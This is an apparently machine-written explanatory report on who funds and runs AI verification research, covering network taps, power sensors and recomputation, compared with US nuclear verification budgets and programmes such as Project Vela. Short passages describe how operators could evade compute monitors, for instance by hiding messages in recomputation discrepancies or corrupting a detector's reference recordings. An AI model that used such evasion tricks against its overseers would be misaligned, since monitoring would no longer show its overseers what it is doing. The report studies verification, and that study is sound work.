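# Who funds and runs AI verification research, compared with nuclear verification programs

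## What verification research is, and what it means to fund or own it

AI verification research is work on tools for checking claims about how people use AI chips, models and data centres. Verification means checking, with evidence a rival would accept, that a party is keeping to an agreed rule, such as a ban on training models above a certain size or on releasing powerful models before testing them. The hardest case, an agreement between states that distrust each other, motivates most of the research.

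A state that limits its own AI work while a rival does not may fall behind, so each side wants proof before it signs an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so. But the evidence that would settle whether a data centre follows the rules (the model's weights, the training code, the customers' data) is also what its owner most wants to keep from competitors and foreign spies. One detailed draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training. It relies on verification because the parties would not trust each other.

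Governments and companies have begun to ask for something of this kind. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes a July statement in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in September Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, neither of which needs inspectors. The understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that humans should control major military AI decisions is harder to verify, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today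 and only somewhat more so after five years of serious effort. They are much more hopeful about rules on what data centres compute, which they think states cannot verify now but could within those five years.

### Ways of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, calls the party whose conduct is in question the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. The prover declares what its data centres are doing. The verifier has to establish that the declaration is true, that the declared work complies with the rules, that the known data centres do nothing else, and that no hidden ones exist. A prover that wants to cheat will target whichever of these checks is easiest to evade, so a scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

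Some verification equipment is already built into AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are changes to AI hardware, or to the software running on it, that make its use easier to verify. Such features could give the clearest view of what a chip does, but Baker and colleagues doubt that present versions would withstand a determined state. Researchers on small budgets have broken similar features, the verifier may not trust the factory, and many flaws in silicon can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

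A network tap copies the data passing between AI chips, or in and out of the building, so that it can be compared with declared activity without relying on the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a tap on the lines that connect a data centre to the outside world. The verifier receives only hashes, short fingerprints computed from the data, and can later demand that the prover submit the data behind any of them to a secure checking facility. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random demands catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so when one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 demands have a 96% chance of catching one. The device is still a design. A related device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would attach to AI chips and check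 compliance with agreed rules while keeping other data private.

Analog sensors measure physical by-products of computing, such as power draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 and fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. However, an operator who secretly runs training while the verifier is making the recordings can leave the detector unable to recognize training, without setting off an alarm. Monitoring whole facilities is less proven. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a fairly slow meter could pick out large training runs, but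 tested this only on simulated power data.

Recomputation means rerunning part of a declared workload on trusted machines to see whether the results match. Results can differ slightly even when the operator is honest, because the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the rounding, and a cheater could hide messages or extra work in these small discrepancies. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that when a finished model answers requests, most modern software gives results that repeat to the last bit, provided the operator records details such as how many requests the chip handled at once. Both sides would also have to be satisfied that the trusted machines compute correctly and leak nothing, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought would be difficult.

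Other methods rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They need little new technology, and a big AI project has many potential witnesses (Baker and colleagues counted 1,254 contributors listed in Google's Gemini paper). They can also help to find hidden data centres, which meters on known buildings cannot detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposed schemes and concluded that finding hidden data centres is the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. Satellites reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart stress that giving inspectors physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist.

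### Nuclear counterparts

Arms control has a rough equivalent for much of this. Seismic monitoring uses instruments far from a test site to detect the ground waves from an underground nuclear explosion, much as a power meter detects AI training from outside the server racks. In safeguards inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares the nuclear material a state has declared with the evidence from inspectors, cameras and seals. Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from the IAEA's.

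Warhead authentication is the closest parallel. An inspector has to confirm that a sealed object is a real warhead without learning how it works, so the instrument measures the object's radiation and displays little more than a yes or a no. Some systems compare that measurement with a template, which is a measurement from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Like Kimpson's current probe, these systems produce worthless results if the reference is false.

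*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* lists what advanced chips have in common with nuclear material. Both have civilian and military uses and take a great deal of capital to produce, and inspectors can count both and trace them through a narrow supply chain. It also notes that an AI agency, like the IAEA, would depend on the consent of member states. AI is harder to verify because a chip's use can change quickly, while plutonium under seal stays the same. In Kimpson's experiment, a chip switched back and forth between permitted work and training, in spells as short as five seconds.

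### Who does what

Turning any of these ideas into something an inspector could carry into a foreign data centre takes six different jobs:

- paying for the research;
- employing the researchers;
- holding the test site, which for AI means racks of current chips and eventually a working data centre;
- setting requirements, such as which claims the tool must check, how often it may raise a false alarm, and what it must never reveal;
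- attacking the prototype to find its flaws, or red teaming;
- taking over the finished tool, with the duty to manufacture, install and repair it and to train people in its use.

One body can do all six jobs, but the current pilots divide them up. Kimpson works at the University of Melbourne and in the research programme MATS, while Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, had the chip. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes another arrangement, in which the startup Lucid Computing runs a test bed of H100 servers while a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This split is sensible because a firm that tests its own equipment has a reason to be lenient. Amodo also asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, which suggests that the builders are still waiting for someone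 to set the requirements. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave open which organisations should do the last job, carrying out the checks.

An institutional owner is the body responsible for a line of research. It sets the requirements, keeps the staff and test sites, and takes over the finished tools. A funder is not necessarily an owner. For example, a foundation can pay for a good prototype and move on when the grant ends, leaving nobody responsible for maintaining it.

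If one government develops a verification tool alone, a rival may also suspect that it is a listening device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, open designs, perhaps developed jointly. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats research and development that both countries could trust as a separate problem to work on.

### Which money counts

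Any total for AI verification depends heavily on which spending it includes. Core spending is money aimed at verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other. The total excludes adjacent spending, which may help with that but has another purpose. The main kinds of adjacent spending are chip security, evaluations of AI models, and research on trust between AI agents, meaning programs that act and bargain for different owners.

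Spending is classed as core or adjacent by its purpose, however useful the result turns out to be. Verifiers may well end up relying on Nvidia's Confidential Computing, but the cost of developing it is adjacent because cloud customers already want it to keep their data from the company that runs the servers. A project to find out whether the same feature survives attack by a state that owns the chips would be core. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon is adjacent, while proving to a foreign government that the tested model is the one in use is core. A harder case is the pilot of confidential safety evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, ran with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. A treaty might need exactly this technique, but the pilot is adjacent because the parties were cooperating and no agreement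 between rivals was at stake. Where a programme has both verification and other purposes, only the part with a stated verification aim is core.

Budget figures also come in several kinds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a US administration asks Congress for $40 million for an AI verification office next year (the request), and Congress appropriates $30 million (the enacted sum). The office announces a five-year programme worth $100 million (the programme envelope), and in its first year it signs one award, $6 million over three years to a university laboratory. A news story could accurately cite any of these four figures for the office. Per year, the envelope comes to $20 million and the award to $2 million, and the laboratory may have spent less than $2 million by December. An envelope is best read as a plan, since a later Congress can cut it and the office may not find enough good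 applicants.

### How to tell which input binds

Suppose that five engineers have a working network tap and two years of salary, and no company will let them install it in a data centre. Doubling their budget would hardly bring the finish date forward, and neither would five more colleagues. What they lack is industry access: permission to use or inspect what companies control, such as chip firmware, signing keys, design documents and working data centres. Access is then the binding constraint, the input whose increase would shorten the schedule most while the others stay fixed. In another project it might be money or talent. (Koopmanschap and Barten use the phrase in a different sense, for the part of an enforcement scheme that gives way first.)

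The best evidence of what limits the research would come from cases where only one input changed, such as a team that won a large grant and then either sped up or didn't. Such cases are rare, so most of the evidence is indirect. If money is the main limit, funders are probably turning away strong proposals from teams that already have people and a test site. Funded posts that stay empty for months suggest a shortage of talent. Engineers who have money and colleagues but work on simulations or stand-in hardware are probably limited by a lack of access.

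None of these signs is conclusive. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre because they had no measurements from a real one. This looks like a shortage of access, but a rich enough funder could have built or rented a cluster and metered it. More money could also fix a shortage of talent, given time to train people. Researchers' testimony should be discounted somewhat, since nearly every researcher would welcome a bigger grant whether or not lack of money is what limits the project.

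The resources needed may also differ from tool to tool. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to take a few months to build a demonstration version of their gateway device with cheap parts, so a modest grant and the right people might be enough for that stage. The most thorough network taps, according to Baker and colleagues, would require changes to proprietary hardware that sits next to the AI chips or shares a package with them, and only the manufacturers can make those changes. Scher and Thiergart list flexHEGs and mutually trusted data centres among the projects that must start early. Where delays come from steps that must be done in order, starting earlier may help more than adding money, staff or access.

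## What the US Department of Energy spends on nuclear verification

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, funds nuclear verification research in the United States. NNSA publishes its budget by program and by site, but no line is named "nuclear verification research", so the total depends on what one counts. For fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), it could be $103 million under a narrow definition or $712 million under a broad one. Checking arms control agreements alone costs less than $103 million, but NNSA's current budget tables do not show how much less.

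### The nonproliferation account

The figures come from the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which explains the department's budget request for fiscal year 2027 (FY2027) and lists the amounts Congress enacted for the previous two years. Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation is one of NNSA's four accounts. Congress enacted $2,367.0 million for it in FY2026, and the administration has requested $2,389.6 million for FY2027.

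Most of that money has little to do with verification. In FY2026 NNSA had $531 million for counterterrorism and emergency response, including the teams that would deal with an improvised nuclear bomb, and $525 million for securing radioactive and nuclear material and catching smugglers. It had another $328 million for removing weapons-usable uranium and plutonium from civilian use and disposing of the surplus. The FY2027 request is 1% higher in total than the year before, but it would raise counterterrorism and emergency response by 29% and cut the nonproliferation programmes by 10%. Verification and detection would stay almost level.

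The Department of Energy spends far more on nuclear weapons than on nonproliferation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), NNSA had $25.4 billion in regular appropriations for FY2026, of which $20.4 billion was for Weapons Activities. The administration wants $7.1 billion more for weapons in FY2027, an increase about three times as large as the whole nonproliferation account.

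The lines that bear most directly on verification are these, in millions of dollars:

| Budget line | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and Verification | 118.1 | 102.8 | 104.0 |
| Proliferation Detection | 305.7 | 300.0 | 296.2 |
| Nuclear Detonation Detection | 309.5 | 309.0 | 318.4 |
| Sum of these three lines | 733.3 | 711.8 | 718.6 |
| Nonproliferation Stewardship Program | 124.9 | 162.0 | 174.4 |
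| Whole nonproliferation account | 2,396.0 | 2,367.0 | 2,389.6 |

### Congress and the 2027 budget

FY2027 began on 1 October 2026, and by early December Congress had still not settled the account. The two armed services committees, which authorize programmes but do not supply the money, backed the full request. The House Appropriations Committee, which does write spending bills, proposed only $2,084.8 million in May. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a 13% cut, while the House Appropriations Committee Democrats call it 12%. Both are right, because one compares the bill with the request and the other with what Congress enacted for FY2026. The committee wanted to make other countries less dependent on the United States and to narrow the work on securing nuclear material. (Its report also encouraged NNSA to share what it knows about tamper-resistant hardware with companies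 that make AI hardware.)

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own energy bill on 12 November. The government has been running on a stopgap law that apparently expires on 11 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a proposal dated 8 December, would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026), the proposal would provide full-year funding only for the legislative branch and for military construction and veterans. NNSA would still be without full-year funding. Stopgap laws usually fund programmes at close to the previous year's rate.

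The FY2026 figures are therefore the latest that Congress has finalized. They also came late. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026), Donald Trump signed them into law on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year.

Congress cut the account by 8% in two years, before adjusting for inflation, from the $2,581.0 million that the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* lists for FY2024. The administration had requested a deeper cut, to $2,284.6 million in FY2026, about $82 million less than Congress provided. If the House committee's figure for FY2027 became law, the account would be 19% smaller than in FY2024. In April some senators questioned NNSA officials about cuts to both the nonproliferation budget and its staff.

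### Arms control verification alone

NNSA has a subprogram called Nuclear Verification. Its tasks appear to include developing ways to monitor warheads, chemical weapons and the production of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible). Its staff also stay ready to help negotiate and carry out future agreements. The department mentions nuclear-weapon-free zones, novel weapon systems and "potential arms control with Russia, China or others". Much of this work prepares for agreements that nobody has signed, and in that respect it resembles AI verification research.

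The Department of Energy's spending on nuclear verification is hard to establish. Nuclear Verification is one of four subprograms of Nonproliferation and Arms Control, a program that had $212.0 million in FY2026. The other three handle international safeguards, export controls and civil nuclear cooperation. For FY2027 the department introduced new reporting categories that cut across the four subprograms, and it gives dollar figures only for these categories. One of them, Monitoring and Verification, combines arms control work with safeguards and some export control work.

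A reasonable guess is that the department spends a few tens of millions of dollars a year on arms control verification, but its published tables don't support a more exact figure. The total is presumably well under the $102.8 million in the Monitoring and Verification line, which also has to cover safeguards. For the low end, the department's table of spending by site shows $9.7 million from Nonproliferation and Arms Control for Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. Warhead verification is the only work the department describes at Pantex under this programme, though some of the money may go to other things. The national laboratories also do verification work, which would add to this figure.

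### The Monitoring and Verification line

Congress gave Monitoring and Verification $118.1 million in FY2025 and $102.8 million in FY2026, a cut of $15.3 million, or 13%. This accounts for all of that year's reduction in the Nonproliferation and Arms Control programme, whose total funding fell by $15.0 million. Of the programme's other two categories, one rose and the other fell, each by less than $7 million.

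The administration's FY2027 request would restore about $1 million of this. Its projections reach $115.2 million in FY2031, still less than Congress provided in FY2025. These projections probably mean little, because they seem to follow a formula in which this line and both detection programmes all grow by 2% a year from FY2028 on.

Judging by the department's description, this budget line mainly supports the IAEA and its safeguards inspections, besides arms control. NNSA helps the IAEA check that nuclear material in 190 countries stays in peaceful use and work out what remains of Iran's nuclear programme after the American military operations there. It also teaches partner countries to track their nuclear material, carries out US safeguards obligations, and runs tests on Project Carousel, a uranium enrichment platform for training and trying out new safeguards tools. Some of the money goes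 to work less closely related to verification, such as providing experts to help the government intercept sensitive exports on their way to countries that might use them in weapons.

Safeguards are verification in the full sense, so including them makes the budget line too high only for a comparison with arms control or with research. Much of the safeguards work helps an existing inspectorate do its job, and AI has no inspectorate. The department does not separate research from this support, so $102.8 million is too high a figure for research, by an unknown amount.

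### Adding the detection programmes

Two research programmes outside the Monitoring and Verification line do much of the nuclear work equivalent to searching for hidden data centres. In FY2026, Proliferation Detection had $300.0 million and Nuclear Detonation Detection had $309.0 million. With Monitoring and Verification, the total is $711.8 million, or 30% of the nonproliferation account.

Proliferation Detection develops sensors and methods for finding foreign nuclear weapons programmes and working out what they are doing. The department says it wants to be able to monitor them "irrespective of treaties or agreements". In FY2027 its researchers would keep developing ways to track foreign warheads through assembly, transport, storage and dismantlement, to help military planners and intelligence agencies as well as nonproliferation officials. The same budget line covers the interception of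 smuggled nuclear material, replacements for radioactive sources and early work on remote sensing in space.

An instrument for inspecting warheads under a treaty has to satisfy two governments. A sensor that the United States uses for its own information is easier to build in that respect, because the United States can keep the design secret and collect everything the sensor can measure. Research on such sensors may therefore do little to solve the problem of satisfying both governments, which is what makes warhead authentication difficult.

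Still, the two kinds of work overlap. The Proliferation Detection programme also aims to improve safeguards, and its national test beds for new sensors could presumably be used to test treaty equipment too. A government that can find undeclared sites by itself also has less to fear from signing an agreement. The department does not divide the $300.0 million by purpose.

Nuclear Detonation Detection also includes the production of satellite equipment, which is even further from research. NNSA builds sensors that detect nuclear explosions from orbit and delivers them on a schedule negotiated with the US Space Force. Its staff then help fit the sensors to their satellites and test them before and after launch. The department lists the sensors' missions as nuclear warfighting, space control and monitoring of nuclear test treaties. The same sensor can show a commander where a bomb has gone off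 and detect a banned nuclear test, so its cost can't be cleanly assigned to one mission or the other.

The rest of the line funds research on detecting tests from the ground, using seismic waves and the radioactive material that escapes. Small underground explosions that a state has tried to conceal are hard to detect, so NNSA sets off its own low-yield explosions in field experiments to learn how to recognize them. The administration wants $9.4 million more for the line in FY2027, mainly to speed up this work. The budget tables do not show how the $309.0 million is divided between satellites and ground-based detection.

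The department also changed its description of the satellite sensors' purpose, from "treaty monitoring and military missions" in the FY2026 budget document to "monitoring and military missions" in the FY2027 one. The change may have no practical meaning, since the fuller description of the programme later in the FY2027 document still includes treaty monitoring.

If nuclear spending is classed by purpose, as AI spending is, nearly all of the Monitoring and Verification line is core and most of the detection money is adjacent. On that basis, $102.8 million is the best single figure for what the department spends on checking agreements. The $711.8 million is a broader figure for what it spends on finding out what rivals are doing, whether or not they have agreed to anything. Comparing that sum with AI research that deals only with declared data centres would be unfair. But if the AI total includes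 work on finding hidden data centres, the nuclear total should include at least part of Proliferation Detection.

### Payers outside the department

Others pay much of the cost of using these tools. NNSA builds the satellite sensors, but the Space Force provides the satellites. IAEA member states fund the agency's inspectors, and another group of governments funds the preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear tests. The United States contributes to both bodies mostly through the State Department. NNSA's account includes technical help for the IAEA but not the general budget of either organisation, so even the $711.8 million excludes most of what governments spend on field inspectors and running monitoring stations.

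### Laboratories, test sites and people

Most of the money for Nonproliferation and Arms Control goes to national laboratories. Six of them share $165 million of the $212.0 million for FY2026: Los Alamos has $41.1 million, Lawrence Livermore $34.4 million, Oak Ridge $24.8 million, Pacific Northwest $24.6 million, Sandia $24.1 million and Argonne $16.0 million. Los Alamos and Livermore also design the country's warheads, so their verification researchers have colleagues who know what an inspector would be looking at and what the inspector's instruments must not reveal.

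These laboratories also do plenty of other work. Los Alamos has $377.4 million from the nonproliferation account in FY2026, including $108.7 million for Nuclear Detonation Detection and $89.0 million for counterterrorism. Its share of Nonproliferation and Arms Control fell by 26% that year, but its total from the account fell by 8%. A radiation detector specialist whose verification project ends has a fair chance of finding another project at the same laboratory. Someone on a single grant at a university or a small firm would have a harder time finding other work there.

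The laboratories also have steady funding for equipment. NNSA's nonproliferation research programmes, which include the two detection lines, had $83.9 million for capital equipment in FY2026. The request for FY2027 is $110.5 million, including $25 million for Dirac, a computer at Oak Ridge.

Researchers can test warhead monitoring equipment and rehearse inspections at the Pantex Monitoring and Verification Test Facility, a dedicated site at a working weapons plant. NNSA is also developing what it calls "high-fidelity assets", apparently realistic stand-ins for warheads, to train inspectors. In its FY2026 budget justification, the department planned to "complete significant refurbishment" at the facility, and it repeated the same wording in the FY2027 justification. The work may be late, or the department may have reused the old text. Funding for Pantex from Nonproliferation and Arms Control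 fell from $12.9 million in FY2025 to $9.7 million in FY2026, and the request for FY2027 is $9.8 million.

NNSA funds four consortia in which university researchers work with the national laboratories on basic research. The department describes them as a source of future laboratory staff as well as research. Three belong to Proliferation Detection. The fourth works on nuclear forensics, which traces the origin of nuclear material or of a bomb from physical evidence, and NNSA plans to award a new consortium in that field in FY2027. The budget tables don't list the cost of the consortia. A smaller recruitment effort, a graduate fellowship programme, would get $4.5 million from the nonproliferation account in FY2027.

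Recruiting graduates has not been enough to preserve expertise, so the department also funds the Nonproliferation Stewardship Program, which had $162.0 million in FY2026. That was more than one and a half times the budget for Monitoring and Verification. Between FY2025 and the FY2027 request, Stewardship funding grows by 40% and Monitoring and Verification funding shrinks by 12%.

The department says this is because the American weapons programme and the industry that made its materials have shrunk since the Cold War. Few people at the laboratories now have hands-on experience of enriching uranium, handling plutonium, or developing and testing a weapon. Someone who has never run an enrichment plant may not know which emissions, purchases or routines would reveal a hidden one. Advances in manufacturing and computing have also opened new routes to a bomb, so the remaining experts can't rely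 entirely on what they learned decades ago.

To remedy this, NNSA is building small working versions of the plants. One test bed under development is for uranium enrichment, and another will cover chemically converting uranium and making uranium components at pilot scale. Several laboratories are also getting new facilities for plutonium science. Oak Ridge has the largest share of the funding of any laboratory, $58.9 million in FY2026. The programme also trains future technical leaders for the laboratories and plans to take on a fourth group in FY2027.

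Including the Stewardship Program would raise the $711.8 million to $873.8 million. The detection programmes depend on expertise in making weapons materials, so an estimate of the cost of a lasting verification effort based only on their budgets would be too low. That expertise also serves many other missions, however, which is a reason to leave the programme out. The programme is also evidence that research grants alone may not preserve a field's knowledge. People learned how these plants behave by running them, and stopped learning when there was less to run. At its new uranium centre, NNSA is testing ways to pass on the remaining specialists' knowledge of uranium conversion before what the department calls "the permanent loss of critical expertise".

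## How nuclear verification was built, and what held it back

The laboratories, test sites and steady budgets that NNSA has today took decades to build. In 1959 the United States assigned a new research agency that knew little about seismology to improve the detection of foreign nuclear tests. The histories of five programmes since then give some evidence on whether money, people or access determines how quickly verification develops. They also show that a working tool and an agreement to use it can arrive many years apart, for different reasons.

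### Project Vela

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. This Conference of Experts foresaw few difficulties and proposed a fairly simple system of monitoring stations. American tests over the next few months showed that explosions at high altitude or underground were harder to detect than the experts had assumed. Two panels of scientists then concluded that the plan would need intensive research.

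Officials gave verification research to the Defense Department rather than the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission built the American bombs and employed the people who understood them, but some of its leaders bitterly opposed any limit on testing. In September 1959, the Defense Department passed the work to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now called DARPA), which was less than two years old. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), ARPA signed its first order for the research a few weeks later, with the Air Force.

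Project Vela, as the programme became known, was soon well funded. ARPA requested $37 million for it for fiscal year 1962, $63 million for 1963 and $52 million for 1964. Consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since then, so the 1963 request would be almost $700 million today, close to what NNSA now has for all its verification and detection budget lines. The National Research Council put the cost of seismology alone at $202 million by 1970, or about $2 billion in today's money. Much of that went on installing and running large instrument arrays.

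Some of Vela's funding paid for a worldwide network of standard seismographs. Vela supplied about 125 sets of identical instruments to observatories in some forty countries, and technicians visited about every six months to keep them tuned. Seismologists could compare recordings of the same event from dozens of places without first working out how each instrument distorted the signal. One later head of Vela said the project must have seemed like the dullest thing imaginable, but considered it very important. The network mostly recorded earthquakes and did not serve as an alarm system for a treaty. The earthquake recordings were useful because distinguishing earthquakes from explosions was one of the main scientific problems.

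The money also enlarged the small field of seismology. Before Vela, few first-rate seismologists worked on explosions, and their instruments were well behind those of other sciences. ARPA built up research groups at several universities, which received about $6 million a year until 1983, according to the National Research Council. That was most of ARPA's seismic research budget in lean years such as 1979, when the total was $8 million.

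Vela's satellites took about four years. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, thought that watching outer space for nuclear tests would be extremely expensive, and that nobody would go to the trouble of testing a bomb behind the moon. Some physicists at RAND insisted that suitable satellites would be simple and cheap. ARPA won approval for a modest research programme in November 1960 and later expanded it. The first pair of satellites reached orbit in October 1963, the same month that a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water took effect. ARPA had started work on the sensors before anyone knew whether there would be a treaty, although DARPA's *Vela*, a page in the agency's official timeline, presents them as support for it.

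The satellites worked better than almost anyone had expected, and York had been wrong about the cost. Los Alamos made the radiation sensors, and Sandia designed a logic system with more than 23,000 components. Six months after launch, the satellites had not needed any of their backup systems (Sandia Lab News, 2023). ARPA could therefore space out the later launches and use the time to fit better instruments, although the Air Force initially objected.

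Vela's satellite researchers had unusually good conditions. President Eisenhower took a personal interest in the programme, two weapons laboratories already employed people with the right skills, and satellites can watch a country from orbit without its permission. Because the researchers largely had the talent and access they needed, more money could speed up the work, and apparently did.

Underground detection went more slowly. The Air Force office that ran the existing detection system had expected to control the new research too, and it resented ARPA's role. The office had the experienced seismologists and the classified data, and Jack Ruina, ARPA's director from 1961 to 1963, later admitted that nobody at his agency knew as much. ARPA seldom had more than a hundred professional staff across all its programmes. Vela's managers needed sensitive data to set priorities and avoid repeating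 work, but they had trouble getting it from other parts of their own government. Ruina also regretted not insisting that more people be given access to the data.

By the early 1970s Vela was also at risk of losing its place at ARPA. ARPA's seismic research budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, a drop of about 86% after inflation, and for a time ARPA planned to end the programme. Critics in Congress suspected the Defense Department of playing down how well detection worked because it wanted to go on testing. In 1972 Senator Clifford Case proposed moving Vela to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which negotiated treaties. That agency opposed the move because Vela cost about $10 million a year, as much as all its other work, and it had nobody to run the research. The Senate rejected the transfer by 45 votes to 33 after the Pentagon promised to continue the work,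 so the research stayed with a department that had an interest in more tests.

That interest may have affected which results policymakers heard about, though the measurements themselves may have been objective. Vela's managers gave a lot of attention to ways of cheating, such as testing in dry, loose sediment, where a 20-kiloton explosion might produce the same signal as one or two kilotons in hard rock. They said much less about evidence that the Soviet Union had no deposits deep enough to hide such a test. A bomb in a shallow deposit would leave a crater that satellites could see.

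Unreliable funding can drive researchers away, as happened with a smaller programme years later. In 1990 Congress took money from ARPA to set up this programme of university research under the Air Force. It issued 57 grants or contracts, but the National Research Council says that it had budget difficulties every year and that many leading seismologists chose not to take part.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

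Even with Vela's budget, American seismologists couldn't get the measurement they most needed, the signal from a Soviet explosion of known size. This became a serious problem after 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It prohibited underground tests above 150 kilotons, so a verifier had to estimate the size of an explosion as well as detect it.

Seismologists estimate the yield *Y* of an explosion from its magnitude *m*, using a formula of the form *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*. They find *a* and *b* by fitting the formula to explosions of known yield. As Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain, the United States had published enough yields to do this for its Nevada test site, but the crust and upper mantle beneath the Soviet sites are different. The rock deep under Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of the seismic waves, so an explosion of the same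 yield had a larger magnitude at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan.

A small error in *a* causes a large error in the estimated yield. Suppose that *b* is 0.75 and that magnitudes at Semipalatinsk run 0.35 higher than in Nevada for the same yield. The Nevada formula would then overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and a legal 150-kiloton test would appear to be about 440 kilotons. Seismologists could estimate the correction indirectly, for example from how earthquake waves weaken beneath each site, but they disagreed about its size. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists thought the Soviets had kept to the limit.

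The American government wanted to measure yields on site. The physicist F. K. Lamb describes the method, which relies on the shock wave from a more powerful explosion starting out faster. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the engineers use electrical pulses to measure repeatedly how much of the cable is left. These measurements track the wave's position, from which they work out its speed and then the yield. Lamb notes that this is more intrusive than seismic monitoring. The host has to let foreign specialists work close to one of its nuclear bombs.

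After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the Soviet government became willing to allow this. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats with the dispute. They decided to test the measurement methods on real explosions. The United States set off a bomb in Nevada in August 1988, and the Soviet Union set one off at Semipalatinsk in September. Teams from both countries measured the yield at each site.

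Distant seismic stations recorded the same explosions. For Semipalatinsk, researchers now had a magnitude from the seismographs and a yield from the cables, so they could solve the formula for *a*. They could not tell from one explosion how much results would vary between tests, or calculate a new value for *b*. But both governments now had a direct measurement and did not have to rely on a geological argument. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after they had signed it.

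Lack of access to test sites was clearly the limiting factor here. ARPA spent between $14 million and $18 million a year on seismic research from 1982 to 1987. A bigger budget might have improved the indirect estimates, but it would not have put an American cable in a Soviet test hole. Once both governments were willing, the experiment took little more than a year because the laboratories already had the method and the people.

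### The Trilateral Initiative

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more weapons plutonium than they needed, and they wanted to show other countries that they would not put the surplus back into bombs. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) explains why ordinary IAEA safeguards were unsuitable for this. A nuclear power could withdraw material it had volunteered for inspection, and the IAEA rarely had the resources to inspect that material anyway. The IAEA's usual measurements would also have revealed how the weapons worked, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons.

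The two governments and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative in September 1996 to design a new system. Shea (2001), who was running the IAEA's office for the project, pointed out in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that what inspections can achieve depends partly on when they begin. The working group thought it would take too long and cost too much to wait until the owner had melted and processed the material so that it no longer held any secrets. Following warheads from the moment they came off their missiles would have put too many secrets at risk. The group decided that inspectors should accept plutonium in secret forms, such as warhead cores, without trying to prove that it had come from a weapon.

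The group therefore needed an instrument that would give inspectors only a yes or a no. Its solution was an information barrier, which hides the measurements. The inspectors would check that plutonium was present, that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was no more than 0.1, as in weapons-grade material, and that the mass was above an agreed minimum.

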